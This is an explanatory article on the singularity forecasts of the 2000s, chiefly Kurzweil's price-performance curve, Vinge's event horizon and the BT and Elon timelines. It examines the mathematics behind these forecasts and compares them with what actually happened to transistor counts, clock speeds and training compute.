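# Singularity forecasts of the 2000s: the predicted growth of computing power and the limit of prediction

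## What the singularity forecasts of the 2000s claimed

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast, or the makers of technology so intelligent, that human affairs change fundamentally. The idea is older than the 2000s, but it reached a large public in that decade, mostly through the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued that the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys had grown exponentially for a century and would continue to. He predicted that machines would match the human mind around 2030 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, had put forward an earlier version in 1993. Vinge also expected superhuman intelligence soon, but concluded instead that people would have to discard the models they use to think about the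 future once it arrived.

### Doubling times and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. (Adding the same amount each time gives linear growth.) The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and small differences in it have large effects. Something that doubles every year doubles ten times in a decade and ends up 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as large, while something that doubles every two years doubles five times and ends up 32 times as large. Because the numbers get big so quickly, people count them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three of them.

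Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, used the example of a lake to show why exponential growth surprises people. Lily pads on the lake double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than one percent of the water, decides it is safe to go on vacation, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake completely covered. Seven doublings, which multiply the number of lily pads by 128, were enough to cover it. Kurzweil argued that most forecasters make the owner's mistake because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short period, and they extend that line.

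The most famous exponential trend in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per component, doubles about every two years. (Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating.) The law does not directly describe how fast a computer runs or how much computing power a buyer gets for the money.

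Kurzweil's forecasts are about price-performance, the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, will buy. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explained that every two years a chip holds twice as many transistors, and those transistors also run twice as fast. Computing power therefore quadruples in two years, or doubles every year. "Doubling every year is multiplying by 1,000 in ten years," he told an audience, according to Fortune. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors grows 32-fold per decade, is thus compatible with Kurzweil's thousandfold growth, provided that transistors keep getting faster as they get smaller.

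Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and some other kind of computer to take over. He also thought the doubling time of computing power was shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by its end.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers, including Kurzweil, present it as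 von Neumann's own. Ulam wrote only that progress accelerates, a weaker claim than the exponential progress Kurzweil found in the sentence.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

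Vinge (1993) brought the word and the mechanism together in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper cited both Ulam and Good but changed what the word meant. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essential change was the arrival of minds greater than human, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches. The paper named four ways such minds might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depended in large part on better hardware.

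By the mid-2000s, the word "singularity" covered several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence who advocated one of the positions, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this claim is that technology follows curves smooth enough for people to predict fairly precisely when a given invention, such as artificial intelligence, will arrive.

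The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is named after the boundary around a black hole. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky shares this view. In this view, technology that improves intelligence produces better designers, who can then improve the technology further. In the strong version, if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

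Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three schools together, although their strong claims tend to contradict one another. The categories fit ideas better than people. Vinge's paper, for instance, takes its timing from the hardware trend, its mechanism from Good and its conclusion from the event horizon. Yudkowsky also credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Vinge himself pointed to Ulam's earlier use, and only gave the word its modern meaning.

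### The dates

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty years" for the past thirty years. His range was close to the hardware forecasts he reported from a 1992 workshop, where most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of 1992 were as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come. In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same range.

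The roboticist Hans Moravec confined his main forecast to hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extrapolated past trends and concluded that machines with enough processing power and memory to match the brain would be cheap in the 2020s. He put the brain's processing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An earlier estimate of his was ten times lower but gave nearly the same date. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that it had led him to expect a $10,000 computer with that lower level of power in about 2020 or 2030.

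Kurzweil also revised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 2001 essay he put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, some 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains, his round number for the human race. Kurzweil (2005), in *Singularity is Near Appendix*, halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ cps and kept both dates. He had little reason to change them. If computing power doubles every year, halving the estimate moves the dates by only one year, and even a tenfold error moves them by only a little over three. Such a forecast is much more sensitive to an error in the doubling time. If computing power doubles every two years instead of every year, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years instead of ten.

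Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he gave separate dates for intelligence. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly named 2029 as the year by which an AI will be able to do everything a human can. He predicted that by 2045 people would have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and he called this the singularity. The dates vary by one or more years between accounts. The German trade paper Computerwoche listed 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020, a computer simulation of the whole brain in 2025, machine intelligence with the range and subtlety of a human's in 2030, and the singularity in 2045.

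In the singularity Kurzweil forecast for 2045, growth becomes so steep that it looks vertical to an ordinary human observer. He was explicit that growth rates stay finite, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, where a quantity goes to infinity.

In Britain the best-known forecaster of this sort was Ian Pearson, head of the futurology unit at the telecommunications company BT. In May 2005, when Sony's PlayStation 3 was new, Pearson estimated that the console had one percent of the power of a human brain and said that the PlayStation 5 "will probably be as powerful as the human brain", according to BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005). He also said the PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as the model before it, according to AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). Two more increases of that size would have given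 the PlayStation 5 the power of about twelve human brains, so his forecast was cautious by his own figures.

Pearson also thought it possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020. He expected that rich people would be able to download their minds into a machine by 2050, and that everyone else would follow around 2075 or 2080.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
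| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match the brain in cheap machines | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing power of one brain for $1,000 | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Computing power of all human brains for $1,000 | about 2049 |
| Pearson, 2005, in BetaNews | Game console as powerful as the brain | PlayStation 5 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Pearson, 2005, in AFP | Conscious, superhuman computer possible | before 2020 |
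| Kurzweil, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI that can do everything a human can | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, in *Machines of Loving Grace* | Singularity | 2045 |

The first four rows are about hardware and the last four are about minds. A computer can meet a hardware forecast without showing any intelligence.

### Two timelines from the period

Two public collections of forecasts from these years are useful for checking what futurists actually claimed. BT published one in August 2005. Elon University in North Carolina compiled the other for its "Imagining the Internet" project, from predictions made between 2000 and 2006.

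Neild and Pearson (2005), in *2005 BT Technology Timeline*, listed several hundred developments, most of them with a window of about five years or a decade. They offered the entries as possibilities for starting off workshops, which is a good deal less than a firm prediction. Computing power appears only as a string of milestones:

- a supercomputer as fast as the human brain, 2006–2010
- a supercomputer exceeding one exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second), 2011–2015
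- a desktop computer as fast as the human brain, 2013–2017
- chips with 1 billion transistors, 2006–2010, and with 10 billion, 2011–2015

The BT timeline gives no growth factor per decade, and its milestones imply different ones. Ten times as many transistors in about five years is a hundredfold increase per decade, faster than Moore's law but slower than Kurzweil's yearly doubling. The step from supercomputer to desktop implies much faster growth. If the supercomputer costs $10 million and the desktop $1,000 (BT gave no prices), the cost of a brain's worth of computing falls ten-thousandfold in about seven years, or roughly 500,000-fold per decade. Even if the two milestones are eleven years apart, the most their date windows allow, the cost falls more than 4,000-fold per decade.

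Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150* gives no growth factor per decade either. Its only computing speeds are for the world's fastest machines, whatever their cost. In the part for 2010 to 2014, the university noted that IBM had doubled the speed of its Blue Gene/L supercomputer in 2005 to about 280 trillion calculations per second, and that Japan's technology ministry was aiming for 10,000 trillion by 2011, close to the capacity of a human brain. Reaching that target would mean a rise of about 36-fold in six years, or nearly 400-fold per decade.

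Neither timeline contains the claim that computing power would grow by "a thousand to a million" times per decade. Doubling every year produces the lower figure, and doubling every six months would produce the upper one. A similar pair of numbers appears in *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Explaining Vinge, Broderick wrote that imagination fails when change runs at a thousand times the usual rate, "let alone a million times", but he was describing the pace of change in general, not forecasting computing power.

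The Elon timeline also shows how forecasts become more definite as people repeat them. Pearson had said that a conscious computer was possible before 2020. In its entry for 2020, Elon University reported that he projected robots would be fully conscious by then. Neild and Pearson had put "self-aware machine intelligence" in an appendix of wild cards, with 2015 as the earliest date. Elon University listed it among the possibilities "by 2015", without the wild-card warning. The main BT list gave a later date, the 2030s, for robots mentally superior to humans.

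An Elon University entry for "2045 or beyond" describes the singularity as a time when technology changes the world "beyond the ability of humans to comprehend or predict". The date is Kurzweil's, but the description is much closer to Vinge's view, which Kurzweil rejected. In 2001 he answered the argument that nobody can see past the event horizon by saying that human powers of abstraction are good enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. Vinge used the growth of hardware to date the event but thought the world after it was unknowable, while Kurzweil used the same growth and went on to describe the rest of the century.

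Two claims are in dispute, and a person can accept either one without the other. The first is about how fast computing grows, including whether $1,000 buys a thousand times more calculation with each decade and whether that pace increases. The second is about how far ahead anyone can predict.

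## How a thousandfold per decade becomes a millionfold

Growth of a thousandfold per decade becomes a millionfold if the doubling time falls from a year to six months. Kurzweil thought it was falling. He took the dates in his forecasts from a curve he fitted to the speeds and prices of old computers. He also had a small mathematical model of why the doubling time should fall, which was meant to explain the curve's shape.

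### Knowledge, computing power and money

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil worked with V, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumed that better computers help engineers learn faster, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

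Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil called this result a "regular Moore's Law".

It did not match his data, in which the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. So he added a third quantity, N, the amount the world spends on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at a rate g of its own. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending as well as to computing power:

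dW/dt = kNW, where N = N₀e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by W shows what has changed. The growth rate of knowledge used to be a constant. Now it is kN, and it rises as fast as spending rises. Adding up all the growth from the start until time t gives

ln W = ln W₀ + (kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Here the logarithm of W contains an exponential, so W is an exponential of an exponential. This is double exponential growth.

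The essay gets the last step wrong. Its final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which Kurzweil described as a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), a single exponential with time squared in the exponent. Its growth rate rises linearly, as the model would predict if spending grew by the same number of dollars every year. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote the same assumptions as derivatives and solved them correctly.

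The slip makes little difference to the forecasts, because Kurzweil took his dates from a separate formula that really is a double exponential. It would not have moved the dates much anyway, because a time-squared curve drawn through his values for 1900 and 2000 is hard to tell apart from his own curve over the period he cared about most. It is slightly above his curve in 2050 and almost six orders of magnitude below it by 2100.

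A more serious difficulty is that nobody measures W. Since V is proportional to W, W drops out of the equations, leaving the claim that the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending. If spending doubles, the doubling time halves. Kurzweil's own numbers do not fit this. He wrote in the book that the world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation and would spend $1 trillion by 2030. (In his appendix, spending is already about $1 trillion.) A tenfold rise in spending should make the growth rate ten times higher, so that by 2030 computing power would double about every six weeks. But in the curve he fitted to the data, the growth rate rises by only 36 percent over those 25 years, and the doubling time in 2030 is still ten months.

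So extra money bought much less acceleration than the model requires. Two effects known to economists probably explain this, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes both in its study of feedback in AI research. Doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles what they get done, because they duplicate one another's work, and ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Kurzweil considered his assumptions conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. That is a fair point about existing inventions, but it doesn't account for the growing difficulty of making new ones.

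### The fitted formula, decade by decade

For the curve, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculating machines and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. On a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points bent upward. The formula he fitted to them is

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The table gives the formula's results for other decades. The growth factors are calculated from Kurzweil's formula; he did not publish them.

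| Decade | cps per $1,000 at the start | Growth over the decade | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 0.00001 | 6 times | 46 months |
| 1950s | 1.2 | 28 times | 25 months |
| 1990s | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 220 times | 15.4 months |
| 2000s | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 450 times | 13.6 months |
| 2010s | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,000 times | 12.0 months |
| 2020s | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2,500 times | 10.6 months |
| 2030s | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6,800 times | 9.4 months |
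| 2040s | 1.9 × 10²² | 21,500 times | 8.3 months |
| 2050s | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 79,000 times | 7.4 months |
| 2060s | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 340,000 times | 6.5 months |
| 2070s | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | 1.8 million times | 5.8 months |

The acceleration is more gradual than it looks in the third column. In each decade computing power gains 13 percent more orders of magnitude than in the decade before, and the doubling time halves about every 57 years. Compounded over six decades, that 13 percent increase turns a gain of three orders of magnitude in the 2010s (a thousandfold) into a gain of a little over six in the 2070s (more than a millionfold).

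The formula agrees fairly well with the doubling times that Kurzweil quoted for the past. It gives 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950, where he wrote three, and two years for 1950 to 1966, which matches his figure. For his own time, it gives slower growth than he claimed. He wrote in 2001 that computing power was "now doubling every year", but the formula gives a doubling time of fourteen or fifteen months in 2000 and does not reach one year until around 2015.

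It also reproduces his dates for when $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain (2023) and of the whole human race (2049). The same amounts cost one cent in 2037 and 2059, so the price takes fourteen years to fall by a factor of 100,000 for one brain, but only ten for the human race.

Until the middle of the century, the forecast depends mainly on yearly doubling rather than on the acceleration. In lectures Kurzweil usually argued from plain yearly doubling. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) gives the Human Genome Project as one of his favorite examples. The project had finished only one percent of its work after seven years, but seven more yearly doublings were enough to complete it on schedule, with no shortening of the doubling time. If computing power had simply doubled every year from the formula's value for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, the capacity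 of all human brains by his later estimate, in 2055. The accelerating formula reaches that level about six years sooner. After mid-century the acceleration becomes the main factor, and by 2080 the two versions differ by almost ten orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil's curve may be unreliable even as a summary of the past. He chose which machines to plot, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), crediting the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, warns readers to be wary of data selection in his exponential and double exponential plots. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, independently divides the same history into three growth curves. In the first, from 1890 to 1960, performance for the price doubled every seven years, which amounts to a rise of about fiftyfold between 1910 and 1950. Kurzweil's three-year doubling gives a ten-thousandfold rise over the same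 four decades.

Growth speeds up in both readings, but only a smooth curve implies that it will keep speeding up. If the speed-up came in a few steps, one for each major change in technology, the record does not show when the next step will come or whether there will be one.

Kurzweil also changed what he was counting. His data for 2000 onward assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, programs loosely modeled on the connections between brain cells. He estimated that these cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary calculations, which is equivalent to about six years of progress. A trend from ordinary calculations in 1990 to the cheaper ones in 2010 therefore includes a hundredfold gain from the change of unit. Something like this may explain why the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ cps for 2005, while the book gives "more than 10⁹" for that year's personal computers.

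Kurzweil expected other technologies to accelerate along with computing. He thought communications technology was growing even faster, but that the overall rate of technical progress doubled only once a decade. A century of such doubling would produce about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He put the figure at 20,000 because he thought the acceleration was itself increasing. People who quote him often confuse the growth of computing with the overall rate of progress. By his account, the computing that $1,000 buys can grow a thousandfold while the overall rate only doubles.

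### The milestones in the 2005 book

For the book, Kurzweil kept the formula but based most of the text on round-number milestones. On the book's chart, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps by 2025. He thought shortcuts could move that milestone up to about 2020. Chips designed for a single repetitive job might provide a thousand times more computation per dollar than general-purpose ones, and the idle capacity of computers on the Internet might add another factor of 100 to 1,000. He estimated that the chips alone would save eight years, so 2020 was a cautious choice.

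Some of the later milestones contradict one another. The last column of this table lists the fitted formula's values, with "early 2030s" taken as 2032 and "mid-2040s" as 2045.

| cps for $1,000 in the book | Date in the book | Fitted formula for that date |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (one brain) | 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁹ (a village of about 1,000 brains) | 2030 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁷ | early 2030s | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
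| 10¹⁹ (enough to copy a particular person's brain) | early 2030s | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁶ (all human brains) | mid-2040s | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| more than 10²⁶ | 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The 10¹⁷ figure for the early 2030s does not fit the others. Growth from 10¹⁶ in 2025 to 10¹⁷ in 2032 would be 27-fold per decade, slower than Moore's law. The computing power that $1,000 buys would then have to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. That is exactly a millionfold per decade, or a doubling every six months, if the rise runs from 2030 to 2045, and more than eight millionfold per decade if it starts in 2032. The fitted formula does not reach even a doubling every six months until about 2072, and no smooth curve grows so slowly for seven years and then so fast.

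Going from 10¹⁹ in 2030 to 10²⁶ in 2050 takes growth of only about 3,200-fold per decade. The formula starts lower and ends higher, so it averages about 12,000-fold per decade over the same twenty years. A reader can therefore get a growth rate of 3,200-fold or 8-million-fold per decade from the same book, depending on which two pages the figures come from.

The figure of 10¹⁷ is most likely a mistake or a leftover from a more cautious draft. The formula and two of the book's other milestones all give values for the early 2030s within a factor of four of 10¹⁹. Kurzweil's estimates of how errors would affect his forecast also support this explanation. He wrote that if he had underestimated the computing needed to simulate a brain by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come about eight years later. The delay would be fifteen years for a factor of a million and twenty-one for a billion.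 The successive thousandfold gains therefore take eight, seven and six years, which is faster than doubling every year but much slower than a millionfold per decade.

### Three kinds of growth, and which one becomes infinite

Because the word "singularity" comes from mathematics, it is easy to assume that something in the forecast goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains the name that way, with the rate of progress as the function that shoots off toward infinity. But most kinds of fast growth never do this. The difference lies in how the growth of a quantity A depends on its present size:

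- exponential: dA/dt = kA
- double exponential: dA/dt = kA ln A
- hyperbolic: dA/dt = kA²

Under the first equation, every doubling takes the same time. Under the third, the growth rate quadruples whenever A doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months, then three months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. The solution, A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), has a finite-time singularity at t = 1/(kA₀), where the denominator reaches zero.

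The second equation lies in between. Its doubling times also shrink, but only roughly in the proportions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5. The sum of such terms grows slowly but without limit, so the infinitely many doublings needed to reach infinity take infinite time. Kurzweil's fitted formula, multiplied by 10¹¹, obeys this equation exactly.

Ord gives a general test for whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. The time A takes to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the growth rate at that point. A becomes infinite at a finite date if these times, added up from the starting value to infinity, have a finite total, and not otherwise. The total is finite when the growth rate is A² and infinite when it is A ln A. But replacing ln A with (ln A)^1.01 is enough to make it finite, and no one could detect a difference that small from a century of scattered computer prices.

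Kurzweil described growth rates as finite in his 2001 essay, and wrote in the book that the singularity does not bring infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else. In the book's appendix, he showed that W reaches infinity in finite time if it grows in proportion to W², or to any power of W above one. He rejected such equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched his data.

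Kurzweil also based a justification for the W ln W form on networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. Kurzweil objected that when the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. He argued that the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the network's size, which makes the total proportional to n ln n. If knowledge grew by Metcalfe's rule, the same reasoning would lead to an infinite value at a finite date. Ord independently arrived at the same form by supposing that each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. He thinks the form is plausible but fragile, since duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth below n ln n.

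The fitted formula stays finite at every date, but it eventually predicts impossible amounts of computing power. Kurzweil estimated that a one-kilogram computer running cool could perform up to 10⁴² calculations per second, and he cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the limit for any one-kilogram computer is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. By the formula, $1,000 would buy 10⁴² calculations per second in 2078 and 5 × 10⁵⁰ in about 2090. In 2131 it would buy 10⁹⁰, the book's estimate for the entire universe. The formula must fail before then, and probably much earlier.

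Researchers who fit hyperbolas to history interpret the date at which their curves become infinite in much the same way. One interpretation in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) is that growth must slow down or change character before that date, because real systems are finite. The paper mentions a fit to economic output per person that put the singularity in 2005, three years before the financial crisis, but treats the near match as a coincidence. Ord is more sympathetic to such models. He points out that a hyperbola, like an exponential, can describe a large part of a real process very well and still fail near the end.

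### Why 2045

If nothing becomes infinite, there is no mathematical basis for a particular date. An exponential curve never turns vertical, and where it appears to do so depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil therefore had to choose a threshold, and at first he was vague about it. For the book's anniversary, *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020) reprinted a talk from the early 2000s in which he expected the singularity "somewhere right before the middle of the 21st century".

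In the book, Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps, or perhaps 10²⁰ with the shortcuts, so a year's production would be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ cps. Kurzweil called this roughly equal to the capacity of all living human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ cps. He did not count this as the singularity because it would not yet profoundly expand intelligence. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's production would be a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he set the date of the singularity at 2045.

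AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and finds no reason for choosing a billion. A billion might be an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but that would not explain why the events of the early 2030s would fail to transform human affairs.

The book's other numbers strengthen this objection. Kurzweil called computing power in the early 2030s roughly equal to the capacity of the human race, but the top of his range is a thousand times that capacity. Replacing the stray 10¹⁷ with 10¹⁹ makes even the version without shortcuts a hundred times human capacity. Kurzweil added that machine intelligence would count for more than its raw power suggests, because machines share what they learn and always work at their peak. According to O'Keefe, he expected computers to surpass humans in intelligence by 2027, eighteen years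 before his date for the singularity. Vinge would have called that the singularity, since he defined the event by the arrival of greater-than-human minds.

The date moves a long way with the threshold. Using the fitted formula and holding spending at $1 trillion a year, the hardware produced in a year passes these multiples of all human brains:

| Multiple of all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 |
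| 1,000 | 2034 |
| 1 million | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 2049 |

Each additional factor of a thousand takes another seven or eight years. By the formula, annual production in 2045 is about 24 million times human capacity. It reaches Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times in 2049, the date given in his appendix.

A defender could reply that matching humanity's brainpower only doubles the total, while multiplying it a billionfold must change everything. That is a reasonable argument for a date some time after the early 2030s, but it doesn't settle the choice between 2034 and 2049.

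AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compared one year's production of computers with the total stock of human brains, when he should have used the total stock of computers. The error makes little difference, because when production at least doubles every year, all the computers ever built add up to no more than twice the latest year's output. At these growth rates, a factor of two changes the forecast date by less than a year.

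## Which computing power? What was predicted and what happened

Kurzweil's curve is a forecast of price-performance, and by 2023 it was too high by a factor of roughly 150. People also use "computing power" to mean the amount of calculation used to train one AI model, which has grown more than a millionfold per decade. Whether the forecasts of the 2000s came true depends a great deal on which of these one measures.

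"Computing power" can mean at least six things. Two are transistors per chip and price-performance. Clock speed is the number of steps a chip takes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. The fastest single machine is the world's leading supercomputer, whatever it costs. World capacity is the combined capacity of all computers, or of all computers of one type. Training compute is the total number of calculations it takes to train one model, however long that takes.

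| Quantity | Forecast growth per decade | Actual growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 10-fold (chip industry) to 32-fold (Moore's law) | about 15-fold, 2003–2022 |
| Clock speed | 7-fold (chip industry) | less than 1.5-fold since 2003 |
| Price-performance | 1,000-fold (Kurzweil, for the 2010s) | 4-fold to 66-fold since 2011, depending on chips and years |
| Fastest machine | about 400-fold (Kurzweil) | 330-fold, 2006–2016; 24-fold, 2016–2026 |
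| World capacity | about 6,000-fold (Kurzweil, for the 2020s) | 9,500-fold at the pace since 2024, AI chips only |
| Training compute | none from Kurzweil or BT | about 10 million-fold at the pace since 2020 |

Some of the rates in the last column come from only two or three years of data, and nobody knows whether they will last for ten years.

### Transistors per chip

In the 2000s the chip industry published its own forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), so that its suppliers of machines and materials could prepare. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reports that more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. Andrew Kahng, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the project, because many entries were goals that nobody yet knew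 how to reach, which the contributors called "red bricks".

ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) projected that the number of transistors on a high-performance processor would rise from 439 million in 2003 to 14 billion in 2018. This meant doubling every three years, or growing tenfold per decade, which is much slower than Moore's law. ITRS wanted chips to stay at 310 square millimeters and expected each new generation of smaller transistors to take three years instead of two.

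Chipmakers did better than that. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Extending the roadmap's trend to 2022 gives 35 billion, while doubling every two years from the same starting point gives about 320 billion. The H100 has more transistors than the roadmap's trend partly because it is much larger, at 814 square millimeters. The number per square centimeter grew about ninefold per decade, almost exactly as the industry had forecast, and that forecast held up best of all the 2000s forecasts of computing power.

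### Why clock speeds stalled

The same roadmap was badly wrong about clock speed. The table gives its forecasts in GHz. The 1999 figures come from Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), a report on the next edition.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
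| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| 2013 | | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| 2018 | | | 53.2 |

In October 2003 Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 GHz, slightly ahead of schedule. It reached its top speed of 3.8 GHz a year later, and Intel canceled the planned 4 GHz version. In 2018 the fastest desktop processors reached about 5 GHz, less than a tenth of the forecast, and only in short bursts. By the mid-2020s they had reached about 6 GHz. The industry's forecasts had become more optimistic with each edition just before the growth ended.

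The cause was heat. A chip uses power every time its transistors switch, and to a good approximation

power = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors switching, C the electric charge each one takes per volt, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every transistor to 0.7 times its former length. Twice as many now fit in the same area, so N doubles. C falls to 0.7 of its old value. A smaller transistor also switches faster, so f can rise by a factor of 1.4. If the engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value as well, V² falls by half. Multiplying the four changes gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, which is about 1. The chip has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, and gets no hotter.

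This rule is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who described it with colleagues in 1974. It depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink, and that became impossible. A transistor turns on when the voltage passes a certain threshold. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold must fall too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current leaking through it rises roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. In Kahng's tables for high-performance chips, the threshold falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to almost zero in 2013, and the leakage current rises a thousandfold by 2016.

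Once the voltage stops falling, the same multiplication gives 2 × 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 2, so each new generation of chips gives off about twice as much heat from the same area. A smaller cut in voltage does not help enough. ACM Queue (2003), a computing magazine, concluded that power would become "prohibitively large" if the voltage fell 15 percent per generation while clock speeds rose 40 percent and the logic on the chip doubled. By the formula, power in that case rises about 40 percent per generation, so the 75 watts of a Pentium 4 would become about 430 after five generations.

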